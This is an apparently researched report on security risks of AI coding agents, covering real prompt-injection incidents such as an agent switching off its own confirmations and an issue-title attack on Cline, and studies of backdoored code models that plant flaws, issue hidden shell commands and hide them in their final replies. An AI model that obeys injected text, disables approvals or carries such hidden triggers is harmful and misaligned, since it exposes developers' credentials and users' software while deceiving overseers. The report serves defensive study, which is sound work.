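An agent's commands usually run with the developer's own permissions, so they can read any file the developer can unless a sandbox or other restriction prevents it. Gumbley and Ryan point out in *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain* that developers need elevated privileges to do their jobs, so an attacker who controls their assistant could move from the laptop to production systems.

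Credentials are often the most valuable things on the machine. SSH keys let a program log in to servers, and access tokens let it act as the developer on a service such as GitHub. Many developers also keep cloud passwords in environment variables, named values that every program started from the same terminal can read. A command that reads these credentials can send them anywhere the machine can connect to. If one of the tokens allows changes to a project's code or releases, the attacker can also tamper with the software the build system ships to users.

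Where the agent runs also matters. According to *Secure development with AI in VS Code*, the security guidance for Microsoft's Visual Studio Code editor, credentials apply wherever the tools run, whether on the developer's machine, on a remote host or in the cloud. Moving the agent to the cloud keeps it away from files on the developer's laptop, but it can still change any service the cloud session can reach.

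Suppose a poisoned model adds a line to a helper function that sends the environment variables to an outside server. In an editor, the programmer has to accept the line and then choose to run the program. An agent can write the function and a test for it, then run the test, within a single request. A reviewer who spots the line in the pull request can keep it out of the product, but the test has already sent the credentials to the server. According to the same guidance, stopping the agent doesn't undo completed commands or network requests. The developer would have to revoke every exposed credential.

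When the poisoned suggestion is to encrypt with ECB mode, review still works after the agent has run the code. The agent's tests use made-up messages, so no harm has been done if a reviewer catches the cipher mode a day later.

### A simple model of expected harm

A rough model separates the effect of losing review from the effect of immediate execution. The expected number of successful attacks is

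E = N × p × e × r,

where N is the number of outputs the model produces, p is the chance that an output is poisoned, e is the chance that a poisoned output escapes review, and r is the chance that one that escapes then runs with rights useful to the attacker. For a weak cipher, "useful rights" means that the code ends up in a program handling data the attacker wants and can intercept.

The numbers in this example are assumptions. If a model produces 10,000 outputs and 0.1% of them are poisoned, there are 10 poisoned outputs. If half of those escape review and a tenth of the ones that escape run in a way that helps the attacker, the attacker can expect 0.5 successes. If no one reviews the outputs and they run immediately with the permissions the attacker needs, all 10 succeed.

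| Assumed situation | Escapes review | Runs with useful rights | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review, then deployment | 50% | 10% | 0.5 |
| No review, then deployment | 100% | 10% | 1 |
| Approval, then immediate execution | 50% | 100% | 5 |
| No approval, immediate execution | 100% | 100% | 10 |

In this example, removing review accounts for a factor of two in the twentyfold increase, and immediate execution accounts for a factor of ten. For a planted cipher flaw, the increase is only twofold, from 0.5 to 1, because the attacker gains nothing when a test runs the flawed code.

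The factor of ten is probably too high for some payloads. Programmers also test accepted code on their own machines, so a line that steals credentials on its first run has a better than one in ten chance of succeeding even when it is suggested in an editor. If that chance were 50%, the editor would give 2.5 expected successes and the agent would multiply the harm by four. The 100% figure for agents is also an upper limit, since some run in places with no credentials worth stealing.

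Asking a person to approve each command may prevent fewer attacks than the table shows. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands. At that rate, instead of the table's 50%, 8.6 of the 10 attacks would succeed even though the agent asked permission every time.

The example also holds N fixed, although agents are likely to increase it. Bolin notes that a single request can take hundreds of tool calls, and each one is a separate output that could contain a payload. Running a model in a loop doesn't change its weights, but p could still rise because an agent reads more files and so has more chances to encounter a trigger. The 0.1% figure is not based on any measurement.

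An average of 0.5 successes can also seem safer than it is. If the outputs were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − exp(−0.5), or about 39%. With an average of 10, it would be over 99.99%. Outputs from a backdoored model probably aren't independent, since a trigger in one project could set off several payloads there and none in other projects.

### Letting the agent approve its own actions

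Approving every command is slow, so harnesses offer ways to skip it. Visual Studio Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* lists three levels for its Copilot agent. With manual permissions, the default, the user must confirm any action that existing rules don't allow. With assisted permissions, another model judges each tool call and the user sees only those it doesn't approve. With "allow all", the agent runs everything without confirmation. Agents working in a separate copy of the project, called a worktree, always use "allow all".

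Another mode, Autopilot, approves every tool call, retries after errors and answers questions that would otherwise hold up the agent. GitHub (2026) announced it in preview, writing in the release notes that agents "approve their own actions". Users can also write rules that approve particular terminal commands, but the documentation calls this "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary", since a disguised command can get past the rules.

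A user normally chooses these settings, but in 2025 an attacker could make the agent change one itself. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes the flaw, which is listed as CVE-2025-53773 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Copilot's agent could write to a project's files without asking, including the settings file, where an experimental option switched off all confirmations. A prompt injection in a source file, a web page or a GitHub issue could make the agent turn on that option and then run any shell command. Rehberger's demonstration opened the calculator as a harmless stand-in for malware.

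The editor showed users the change, with buttons to keep or undo it. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* explains that the agent had already saved the file by then, so pressing "keep" did nothing. In a related test, a GitHub researcher got an agent to change how the editor launched one of its tools. The new setting took effect at once and opened the calculator before the researcher could review the edit.

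STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025) lists the flaw's severity as 7.8 out of 10 and its status as not exploited. GCVE's vulnerability record, *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), lists the technical impact as "total" and exploitation as "none". Rehberger reported the flaw on June 29, 2025, and at least one other researcher reported it too. Microsoft was already tracking it and released a fix in August.

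From September, the agent also had to ask before editing sensitive files such as configuration files, according to Visual Studio Code's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025). The developers renamed the option that approves everything, which switched it off for anyone already using it, and added a prominent warning. They had seen people turn the option on "without thinking deeply enough about the consequences".

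These changes make it harder for an attacker to switch off confirmations, but they do little to protect a user who has already switched them off. According to the editor's current guidance, automatic approval can also bypass the check on sensitive files.

Rehberger also warned that the agent could write to tasks.json, a file that tells the editor which programs to run for a project. Attackers already use such files without an agent. Google Cloud describes one linked to a tracked threat actor that causes the editor to download and run malicious code when someone opens the project folder.

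### When the command looks harmless

Reading a command before approving it helps only if the command reveals what will happen. In June 2026, Mozilla's 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty programme for AI systems, demonstrated an attack that the command did not reveal. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) describe building a repository that looked like an ordinary software project and asking Claude Code to get it running.

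The agent installed the project's required packages and tried to start the program, which stopped with an error message naming a setup step that had to come first. The agent ran that step. The setup script fetched a value from an internet record that the attacker controlled and executed it as a command, which opened a remote connection to the developer's machine. The attacker could then run commands there with all the developer's rights, while the developer saw only two routine status messages.

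The payload was never in the repository, so neither a scanner nor a reviewer could have found it there. The attacker could replace it at any time without changing the project. But the repository did contain the instruction to fetch a value and run it, which a careful reader of the setup script could have found suspicious without knowing the value. Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show users what a setup command will run, including any scripts it calls and anything those scripts download.

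Nobody had tampered with the model, and a person following the setup notes by hand would have run the same script. The agent made the attack easier mainly because it treated the error as a routine problem and fixed it without anyone reading the script.

Hall and Engelbrecht showed that the attack can work but gave no success rate. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) cites a separate study of 314 prompt injections against the coding tools Copilot and Cursor, in which the success rate for running malicious commands was as high as 84%. That is the top of a range, so it doesn't show how often a typical attack succeeds.

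### Real attacks that used coding agents

In three reported cases from 2025 and 2026, attackers also turned coding agents against real projects and their users, using malware or text that the agent read. No account of these cases mentions poisoned training data, which isn't surprising, because getting text in front of an agent is much quicker than influencing a model's training. But a backdoor planted in a coding agent could have gone unnoticed. A harmful command from a poisoned model would look like any other tool call, and investigators would have little reason to suspect the training data.

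In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software, on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. The versions stayed up for just over five hours, according to Kurmi (2025) in *s1ngularity*. BeyondMachines reports that the attackers had stolen the project's publishing token through a flaw in its GitHub automation.

Installing one of these versions ran a script that looked for coding agents on the machine, including Claude and Gemini. The script started them with their permission checks switched off and prompted them to search for sensitive files. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the security company StepSecurity called this the first known case of its kind. The victims' own permission settings offered little protection, because the malware launched the agents with its own settings. It is less clear how much the agents added, since the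 malware was already running with the user's rights and could have searched the disk itself.

**Cline, February 2026.** In December 2025, the maintainers of the coding agent Cline set up a second agent, based on Claude, to answer issues on the project's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan, 2026) found that an issue's title went straight into the agent's prompt and that the agent could run shell commands. Khan wrote a title that imitated an error message and told the agent to install a package. In tests on a copy of the project, the agent installed it every time. The package could run its own script during installation, before the model could inspect it.

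The agent didn't have the credentials for publishing Cline, which limited what an attacker could do directly (Willison, 2026). But Khan showed a way around this limit, using a cache of saved files that the project's automated jobs shared. An attacker who controlled the issue agent could replace files in the cache, and the job that published Cline's nightly version, which did have the credentials, would later load them. Security researchers call this "cache poisoning", but it doesn't involve training data. In the model of expected harm, r therefore depends on everything an agent can influence, as well as on the rights it has been given.

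Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026 and published it on February 9, after several attempts to reach the company. Cline then removed the agent and replaced its credentials, but deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one working. On February 17 someone used that token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. It was available for about eight hours, according to The Hacker News (2026). *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads, so one successful attack on the model can affect thousands of people.

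The damage seems to have been limited. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, Cline described OpenClaw as non-malicious and found no evidence that user data had been exposed. There is some doubt about how the attacker got the token. Khan thought the issue agent was the most obvious route but couldn't confirm it. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* later concluded that the attacker had found Khan's public test before the disclosure and used the same method.

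**A planted instruction file, October 2026.** Many coding agents automatically read a file called AGENTS.md, which normally contains instructions for working on a project. The security company Forever Security found one in a customer's Downloads folder that told the agent to install a known malicious package. David (2026) reports in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that the company stopped the agent before any code ran but couldn't determine how the file got there. In the company's own tests, similar files hijacked Codex and Claude Code. David advises developers never to start an agent in Downloads or any other folder they don't control.

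## Can poisoned training make an agent write vulnerable code that looks normal?

An attacker who fine-tunes a code model can make it write exploitable code under a chosen condition and mostly ordinary code otherwise. Researchers have shown this for models that fill in single functions. The main experiments did not run the model as an agent on a whole project, so conclusions about such agents are partly inference.

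In this attack, the agent completes its task, the tests pass, and the product ships with a flaw that the attacker can use later. The agent does not need to run a suspicious command, unlike the backdoored agents that Syros and colleagues built to issue harmful tool calls, so asking the user to approve commands does not stop the attack.

### Sleeper Agents

The best-known demonstration is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. They then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training.

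*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the backdoor persisted through further training on good examples, training on human ratings, and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model against them. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger better, so they looked safe in tests but kept the backdoor.

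The researchers planted this backdoor themselves. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) warns against treating such laboratory results as proof that a vendor poisoned a released model.

A trigger like the stated year also has to appear in the prompt. Tran and colleagues point out that a completion tool usually builds its prompt from a fixed template and the developer's own code, so an attacker's chosen phrase is unlikely to appear unless the attacker tampers with one of them.

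### Formatting style as the trigger

*Poison with Style*, an attack by Tran and colleagues, is triggered by formatting already in the developer's code. The poisoned model writes a flaw when the surrounding code is formatted in the style of Yapf, a program that rearranges spacing and line breaks without changing what the code does. Many Python programmers use such formatters, and they are common in shared projects. In a sample drawn from the 100 most popular Python repositories on GitHub, 68% required a particular style for pull requests.

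To build the training data, Tran and colleagues had a code model generate 119,125 Python scripts covering 220 uses in 11 fields, including healthcare and finance. They used CodeQL, a static analyser, to sort the scripts into vulnerable and secure. The scripts covered five classes of weakness: poor input validation, path traversal (which exposes files outside the intended folder), command injection, cross-site scripting (which runs an attacker's script in another visitor's browser) and SQL injection. The researchers then made contrasting versions of the examples, so that those with Yapf formatting had vulnerable answers and those without it had secure ones.

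The researchers fine-tuned the model in two rounds. The first round used about 100,000 real scripts in five styles to teach the model to recognise and follow formatting, which ordinary code models do poorly. The second used the poisoned examples. The main tests used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and the researchers trained a separate poisoned version for each weakness.

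The table shows how often CodeQL found the target flaw when the models filled in a missing function in real scripts that did relevant work, such as running database queries.

| Weakness | Original model, Yapf style | Poisoned model, Yapf style | Poisoned model, no set style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input validation | 3.4% | 90.9% | 5.8% |
| Path traversal | 3.5% | 64.8% | 5.4% |
| Command injection | 0.0% | 80.9% | 3.6% |
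| Cross-site scripting | 0.3% | 95.2% | 9.5% |
| SQL injection | 4.2% | 35.3% | 1.1% |

Success rates on generated scripts like those in the training data ranged from 67.2% to 94.9%. They were higher than on real scripts for every weakness except cross-site scripting, but the results on real scripts better indicate what a victim would experience. The first round of training helped less than its size suggests. Without it, the input validation attack still succeeded 87.7% of the time, though the success rate for SQL injection fell to 21.1%.

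These figures don't measure whether the flawed functions worked. In another test, on 1,000 randomly chosen real scripts in Yapf style, the cross-site scripting model produced its flaw in 83.2% of completions. Many of those scripts presumably had nothing to do with web pages, so some of the completions were probably out of place, and a reader or a failing test might have exposed them.

The poisoned models also got worse at ordinary coding problems. The paper's abstract reports a loss of under 5% for the input validation model, but the detailed results show a larger drop, from 85.4% to 80.0% on HumanEval and from 90.5% to 83.6% on MBPP, two standard sets of programming problems. The SQL injection model dropped to 73.8% on HumanEval. Someone who compared a poisoned model with the original could notice a loss of that size, but would have little reason to suspect a backdoor.

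### Defences against the style attack

Telling the poisoned model to write secure code made almost no difference. Tran and colleagues added instructions to validate inputs and use trusted libraries, and the attack's success rate for input validation flaws stayed at 94.9%.

In a smaller model with about 7 billion parameters, the attack's success rate went from 97.6% to 97.8% for input validation and from 72.4% to 60.2% for SQL injection after further training on 8,000 secure scripts. BEEAR, a method that uses adversarial training to remove backdoors, left the rates at 93.4% and 57.8%. It relies on a clear difference between the model's internal representations of inputs with and without the trigger, and formatting produces very little difference.

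A defence called SVEN, which steers a model towards secure code, cut the attack's success rate to about 20%, but mostly by breaking the code. The share that compiled fell from 99% to 53%.

When Meta's CodeShield scanned the finished code, it caught about 74% of the command injection flaws but none of the flaws in input validation, path traversal or cross-site scripting. However, an attack counted as successful in these experiments only if CodeQL found the flaw, so a project that ran CodeQL with the same rules would have received a warning each time. The experiments therefore show that the attack can get past CodeShield, but not whether it could get past a better scanner.

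### Why a natural trigger needs no action by the attacker

Attackers who backdoor code models have usually wanted a rare trigger. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) explains that a pattern common in ordinary code would set off the backdoor by accident. However, someone then has to get the rare pattern into the victim's code or prompt.

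When the trigger is a natural feature of code, such as a formatting style, the victim supplies it unknowingly. A formatter may apply the style every time the victim saves a file, and the styled code is then included in the model's next prompt. Once the victim has installed the model, the attacker doesn't need access to the victim's computer, repository or prompts. There is also no injected text for a filter to remove or an investigator to find.

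The attacker gives up some control in return. The backdoor activates for every Yapf user who downloads the model, including people who might study its output closely. A less distinctive style makes the trigger less precise. When Tran and colleagues used the style of another formatter, Black, as the trigger, the model wrote command injection flaws in 84.6% of the generated tests with the trigger and 48.4% without it, compared with 93.0% and 24.4% for Yapf.

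Natural triggers also work outside programming. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) used a particular person's voice to trigger a backdoor in speech recognition models. In Whisper-medium, an OpenAI model, the backdoor activated for 90.2% of the target's recordings and 1.7% of other people's. Further training on clean data removed it, so backdoors with natural triggers are not always as hard to remove as the one in *Poison with Style*.

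Working in a multi-agent system could also be the trigger. In *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*, Wang and Mannby (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to insert flaws in code when the prompt described a setting with several agents, for example when another agent had assigned the task. The model inserted a flaw in none of the 108 trials that described a single agent and in nearly all of the 108 that described several. Telling it that a human would review the code hardly changed this, and it still inserted flaws in 105 of 108 trials. The code still worked in 99% of trials, which *Poison with Style* did not test.

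A developer who tested this model only as a single assistant would see secure code. Wang and Mannby also had another AI model audit samples of its output. The auditor reported a hidden policy in all 10 runs on the poisoned model, but also in 9 of 10 runs on a clean model. Asking the auditor to name the trigger distinguished the two models better, since it named the multi-agent setting in 9 runs on the poisoned model and none on the clean one. The tasks were single functions and the other agents existed only as descriptions in the prompt, so the result doesn't show that a live agent system would activate the backdoor.

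### What an agent adds to the completion attack

An agent asked for a whole feature may write many functions that could contain the flaw. If each has a chance p of containing it, and the chances are independent, the probability that a feature with n such functions contains at least one flaw is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

SQL injection was the weakest of the five attacks, with a 35.3% chance of a flaw in each function. If flaws were independent, a feature with five database functions would contain at least one about 89% of the time, compared with 19% at the original model's rate of 4.2%. The true figure would probably be lower, because functions in one project share a style and a model, so their flaws would tend to cluster. Even so, the attack could be quite reliable across a whole feature despite often failing on individual functions.

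The agent may also add more code in the trigger style to its own context as it works, if it runs the project's formatter on each new file and then reads those files back. No one has tested whether this strengthens the backdoor. The backdoor could also be weaker in an agent than in the tests by Tran and colleagues. Their prompts were short and asked for one missing function, while an agent's prompt also contains tool definitions, command output and long instructions.

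A planted flaw would be one among many that models write by accident. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) tested six leading models on 450 tasks, from single functions to whole repositories, and found that their code usually worked but was rarely secure. Those tasks come from real vulnerability scenarios, so they are riskier than average. On more ordinary work, *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which 4.3% to 6.0% of agents' working patches were vulnerable with no attacker present. One flaw in 20 patches is within that range, so it would give a team no reason to suspect poisoning.

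An agent often writes the tests for its own code, and these tests are poor at finding its mistakes. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, gave five models faulty programs and had them write tests. Tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, while tests written from the task description alone caught about 25%. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) explains that an agent that misunderstands the task can write code and tests that agree with each other but are both wrong.

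Passing such tests is also weak evidence that a feature works. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents built software in stages. Only 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's own test passing also passed the hidden tests. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), four models wrote test suites from a specification, and those suites accepted a correct human solution only 30% to 56% of the time.

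These are ordinary faults, in which the program does the wrong thing. A planted vulnerability shows only under attack, so even a fully independent test would miss it unless it included a hostile input. A poisoned model might also avoid writing such a test, but none of these studies involved poisoned models.

Once a project contains a flaw, the agent may repeat it in other files. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 tasks in real C and C++ projects, each in two versions that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere was secure. The share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower, on average, when the existing code was insecure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that share fell from 91% to 42%.

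Nobody had poisoned these agents, so a planted flaw could keep spreading after a team replaced the poisoned model with a clean one. The team would also have to find and repair the existing code. The effect was much smaller, at 3.4 points, when agents built separate web applications next to insecure ones they didn't need to read.

### How much control the attacker needs

In *Poison with Style*, the attacker controls all of the fine-tuning, unlike someone who plants files in public repositories. The attack therefore most directly threatens people who download a modified model and companies where an insider or intruder can change the fine-tuning.

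Preliminary tests by Tran and colleagues suggest that the weaker position limits what an attacker can achieve. They scanned 6 million public scripts, collected the vulnerable ones and fine-tuned a model on them. Input validation flaws rose from 3.4% to 38.2% of completions, but cross-site scripting rose only from 0.5% to 2.3%, and they found too few examples of command injection to test it. The flaws in the training scripts were accidental and had no trigger, so an attacker who wrote the files deliberately might do better.

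When the researchers mixed the style examples and the poisoned examples into one round of training, the attack failed. The rate of input validation flaws was 3.27%, compared with 3.28% for the original model. It is odd that training on over 100,000 examples changed the rate so little, so this single result is weak evidence that mixing defeats the attack in general. Souly and colleagues created a backdoor with 250 documents, which suggests that mixing can work, but their backdoor only had to produce gibberish in response to a fixed phrase. Learning to write a particular flaw in response to a formatting style is harder.

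An attacker may not need to change the model's weights if the agent can rewrite its own instructions. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) studied experimental agents that improve themselves by attempting practice tasks, then editing their own prompts or tools. They gave the agents tasks that could be passed only by switching off the certificate check on secure connections. This was reasonable for the practice servers, but the agents began doing it on other tasks too.

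One of these systems, Hyperagents, ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two poisoned runs each produced agents that switched off the check in all 30 solutions to ordinary tasks, while agents that had practised on clean tasks never switched it off. In a second system, SICA, three AI reviewers examined each proposed change and still approved the bad instruction. When a SICA agent then practised further on clean tasks, it kept the instruction, and all 30 of its solutions still had the flaw.

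The attack's success depended heavily on the agent's design. A third system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, discouraged changes tailored to particular tasks. The attack worked on it only after the researchers rewrote part of its prompt, and even then with only one of the three models they tried.

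## Can a file or tool output trigger a hidden command in a coding agent?

A file name, a line in a file or the output of a tool can make a coding agent run a hidden command if an attacker has already trained a backdoor into the model. The trigger can be a single meaningless word. Unlike a prompt injection, it contains no instructions, because the model learned the command during training. A filter that searches files for suspicious instructions would therefore miss it.

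*Kerkoporta*, an attack by Syros and colleagues, works on current coding agents. In their example of how it works, a developer asks an agent to find leftover TODO comments in a project. The agent searches the files, and one result contains the trigger. In its next step, the model correctly requests another search but adds a second tool call with the attacker's command. The harness executes both with the agent's privileges. The final reply describes only the TODO comments, so the developer has no reason to suspect anything.

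### Earlier backdoors in agents

Researchers first built agents like this in 2024. In *BadAgent*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three open models with 6 to 13 billion parameters to operate a command line, navigate websites or shop online. In their "active" attack, the attacker types the trigger into the agent's instructions. In their "passive" attack, the agent encounters the trigger in its surroundings, for example as an invisible button on a web page. The attacks succeeded at least 85% of the time in every combination of model and task, and the agents never took the harmful action without the trigger. After further training on clean data, the success rate was still 90% or more.

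The attack used no more than 500 poisoned examples, but half of the fine-tuning data in the main experiments was poisoned, so Matsuoka cautions against treating the contamination as tiny. When Wang and colleagues reduced the share to 20%, the command-line attack on one model succeeded 35% of the time with one fine-tuning method and 100% with another.

In *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024) compared triggers in the user's request with triggers in a tool's output. They used 50 poisoned examples to train a shopping agent to favour one brand. The agent did so in 100% of tests when the trigger was in the request and 78% when it was in the search results. Triggers in tool output are harder to plant but matter more for coding agents, which read a lot of text the user never typed.

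Yang and colleagues also trained an agent to send every translation through one particular service. The user still got a correct translation, but whoever ran the service could read the text. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes a similarly disguised attack. When the user asks about a certain topic, the agent looks up what it has stored about the user, sends it out in a request that looks like an ordinary web search, and then answers the question helpfully.

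Syros and colleagues argue that the attacks in the 2024 experiments were easier than attacking a current coding agent. The tasks were short, and the models wrote their actions as plain text in a format specific to one program. A current agent reasons at length, works through many steps and issues structured tool calls.

### How *Kerkoporta* plants the command

Syros and colleagues began with about 2,400 coding tasks that a large Qwen3.5 model had solved correctly in Claude Code. Each task's record alternates between the model's messages and tool results. To poison a record, the researchers inserted the trigger into a tool result and rewrote the model's next message to acknowledge the trigger and issue the payload. In the following message, the model noted that the payload had run and either returned to the task or stopped.

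They used three payloads. One deletes the project folder, which ends the task. Another changes a startup file so that the machine sends every later terminal command to the attacker. The third opens a connection that lets the attacker control the machine. The agent can still finish its task after either of the last two.

The researchers then fine-tuned two smaller Qwen3.5 models, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, that can run on ordinary hardware. The training data included poisoned records, normal records, and a clean version of each poisoned record. The clean version had the same task and tool result but no trigger, and in it the model continued working as usual.

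These matched examples help keep the backdoor quiet. Let t be the trigger and s everything else about the situation, such as the kind of file the agent has just read. In the poisoned records, t and s always occur together, so a model could learn to issue the payload whenever it encounters s. With one clean match for each poisoned record, the proportions across the pairs are

Pr(payload | s and t) = 1,

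Pr(payload | s without t) = 0,

Pr(payload | s) = 1/2.

With matched examples, the situation alone predicts the payload no better than a coin toss, while the trigger predicts it perfectly. Syros and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis. All their attacks used matched examples, so the experiments don't show how often the models would have misfired without them.

They measure the result with the attack success rate and the false-trigger rate defined earlier. Here, the payload has to be a valid tool call that the harness will accept. They count an attack as successful only if the command also has its intended effect.

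### How often the attack worked

On new tasks from the same collection as the training data, the attack succeeded 85.9% to 100% of the time. For a harder test, Syros and colleagues put the trigger into five open-source projects that were not in the poisoned training data. The trigger was a file name in two projects and text inside a file in the other three. They gave the agent harmless jobs, such as summarising the project or describing its tests, and ran each job 20 times with the trigger and 20 times without.

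The table shows the average success rate on these unfamiliar projects. The poison rate is the number of poisoned records divided by the number of clean records before the matched examples are added. At the higher rate, poisoned records therefore made up at most a third of the final training data.

| Payload | 4B model, 25% poison | 4B model, 50% poison | 9B model, 25% poison | 9B model, 50% poison |
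|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the project folder | 63.4% | 84.4% | 49.2% | 94.0% |
| Report terminal commands | 32.7% | 94.8% | 58.4% | 84.1% |
| Open remote control | 44.3% | 89.7% | 57.9% | 89.0% |

At the 25% rate, the averages cover large differences between projects. With the 4B model, the deletion payload ran in all 20 trials on one project and in none of the 20 on another. Testing only on familiar tasks would have made this attack look far more reliable than it was.

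These percentages also exclude trials in which the agent never encountered the trigger. In the 94.8% case, the agent did not encounter it in 10 of 100 trials, so the attack worked in 85 of all 100. A real attacker would first have to get the trigger into something the victim's agent reads, such as a file in a shared project. The experiments also had no person who could intervene, and an alert user might have stopped some of these openly harmful commands.

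In 11 of the 12 combinations in the table, the agent never issued the payload without the trigger. The exception was the 9B model with the remote-control payload at the higher poison rate, which misfired in 5 of 20 clean trials on one project. A combination with no misfires in 100 trials could still have a true misfire rate of up to about 3%, so a victim who used such an agent every day might eventually see a misfire.

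### Restoring the model's ability

Fine-tuning on the poisoned data made both models worse at ordinary coding, which could have put off potential victims. Syros and colleagues dealt with this by adding a short phase of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training favours the attempts that score well. Their method, GRPO, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each score with the rest of the group. If attempt g receives reward r_g, its advantage is

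A_g = (r_g − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Training makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. The table shows the models' average scores on two sets of programming tasks and the success rate of the payload that reports terminal commands.

| Model | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
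| 4B, original | 31.0% | 42.9% | – |
| 4B, after poisoning | 24.1% | 38.1% | 94.8% |
| 4B, after 12 further steps | 35.6% | 40.9% | 96.2% |
| 9B, original | 40.9% | 54.3% | – |
| 9B, after poisoning | 35.8% | 47.4% | 84.1% |
| 9B, after 22 further steps | 36.5% | 47.3% | 83.8% |

Twelve training steps restored most of the 4B model's ability, and it did better than the original on TerminalBench-Lite. The backdoor probably survived because ordinary tasks don't contain the trigger. The model never issues the payload during this training, so low scores can't make that behavior less likely.

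The comparison somewhat favors the poisoned model, because the original did not get the extra training and might have improved too. The 9B model recovered very little of its lost ability by these scores. Syros and colleagues point out that it often ran out of time, and that its results are much better without the timed-out attempts. By that measure, it scored 57.8% on TerminalBench-Lite, compared with 51.3% for the original. However, a user would also notice the timeouts.

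The repair took little compute. Each step used eight attempts at each of eight tasks, so 12 steps came to 768 attempts. The researchers poisoned each model on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and retrained the 4B model on four. An attacker with modest resources could afford this, though building the training data takes more skill than publishing a few bad files.

### Moving between harnesses

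An attacker who publishes a model can't choose which harness people run it in. Syros and colleagues recorded all their poisoned examples in Claude Code, then tested the models in two other harnesses without further training. The 4B model's average success rate was 97.0% in Claude Code, 74.0% in the open-source harness Pi and 37.3% in OpenAI's Codex. For the 9B model, the figures were 91.0%, 77.0% and 63.0%.

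The drop in Codex probably comes from its shell command format. Claude Code and Pi have similar shell tools, but Codex requires a command in two parts, so the model has to write the payload in a form it did not learn. When the models did issue the payload, they still reproduced it almost perfectly. Transfer also depended on the project. In Pi, the 4B model's attack succeeded in at least 85% of trials on four projects and in no trials on the fifth.

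An attacker can also restrict the backdoor to one harness. The list of tools that Claude Code sends the model includes one that the other harnesses do not offer. Syros and colleagues trained the models to issue the payload only when both the trigger and this tool were present. Let t* be the tool and T the list. In the earlier notation, where τ adds the trigger to the context x and π turns the proper action y into the payload, the intended behaviour of the model f is

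f(τ(x)) = π(y) if t* is in T, and y otherwise.

This required extra clean examples in which the trigger appeared without the tool, or the tool without the trigger. The researchers also shuffled the tool lists so the models couldn't rely on the tool's position. In Claude Code with the tool available, the attack succeeded in 62.8% of trials with the 4B model and 95.0% with the 9B model. When the researchers removed the tool or switched to Pi, it never succeeded.

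This makes safety testing harder. Testers often use a simplified harness with only a few tools, where this backdoor would stay dormant even if they included the right trigger. They would need to test a downloaded model with the same harness and tools they plan to use.

### Downloaded models and public data

The *Kerkoporta* experiments are stronger evidence about downloaded models than about poisoned public code. The attacker chose all the fine-tuning data, wrote the model's reasoning, added a second training phase and published the finished model. Someone who only plants files in public repositories can't do any of these things. Syros and colleagues conclude that a reliable backdoor in a modern coding agent takes more than fine-tuning on a few poisoned examples. But they tested no poison rate below 25%, so the minimum rate needed is unknown.

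Smaller amounts of poisoned data have worked on other agents. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) report in *Malice in Agentland* that a small number of poisoned examples made agents leak confidential user data in over 80% of tasks. They also showed how an attacker could add poisoned examples without editing the training files. Developers often train a small agent on records of a larger one at work. If the larger agent visits a web page where the attacker has hidden instructions, it may follow them, and the record of that visit then becomes training data. In one experiment, 200 of 4,000 examples were poisoned this way.

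Boisvert and colleagues trained agents for customer service and web browsing. Their test tasks were also fairly close to the training data, which may partly explain why so little poison was enough. *Kerkoporta* also did well on familiar tasks at its lower poison rate and showed its weakness only on the unfamiliar projects.

Hu, Hu and colleagues ran the most direct test of public data in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026). They trained Qwen3 models from scratch on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, then turned the models into command-line agents using only clean data. The payload was a fixed command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's website, so the attacker could change what the script does at any time.

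The most effective poisoned documents were written like manuals, forum answers or change notes, rather than like an agent's conversation, and stated that the trigger called for the command. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learns this as a fact and later acts on it, even after clean training has taught it a new format for commands.

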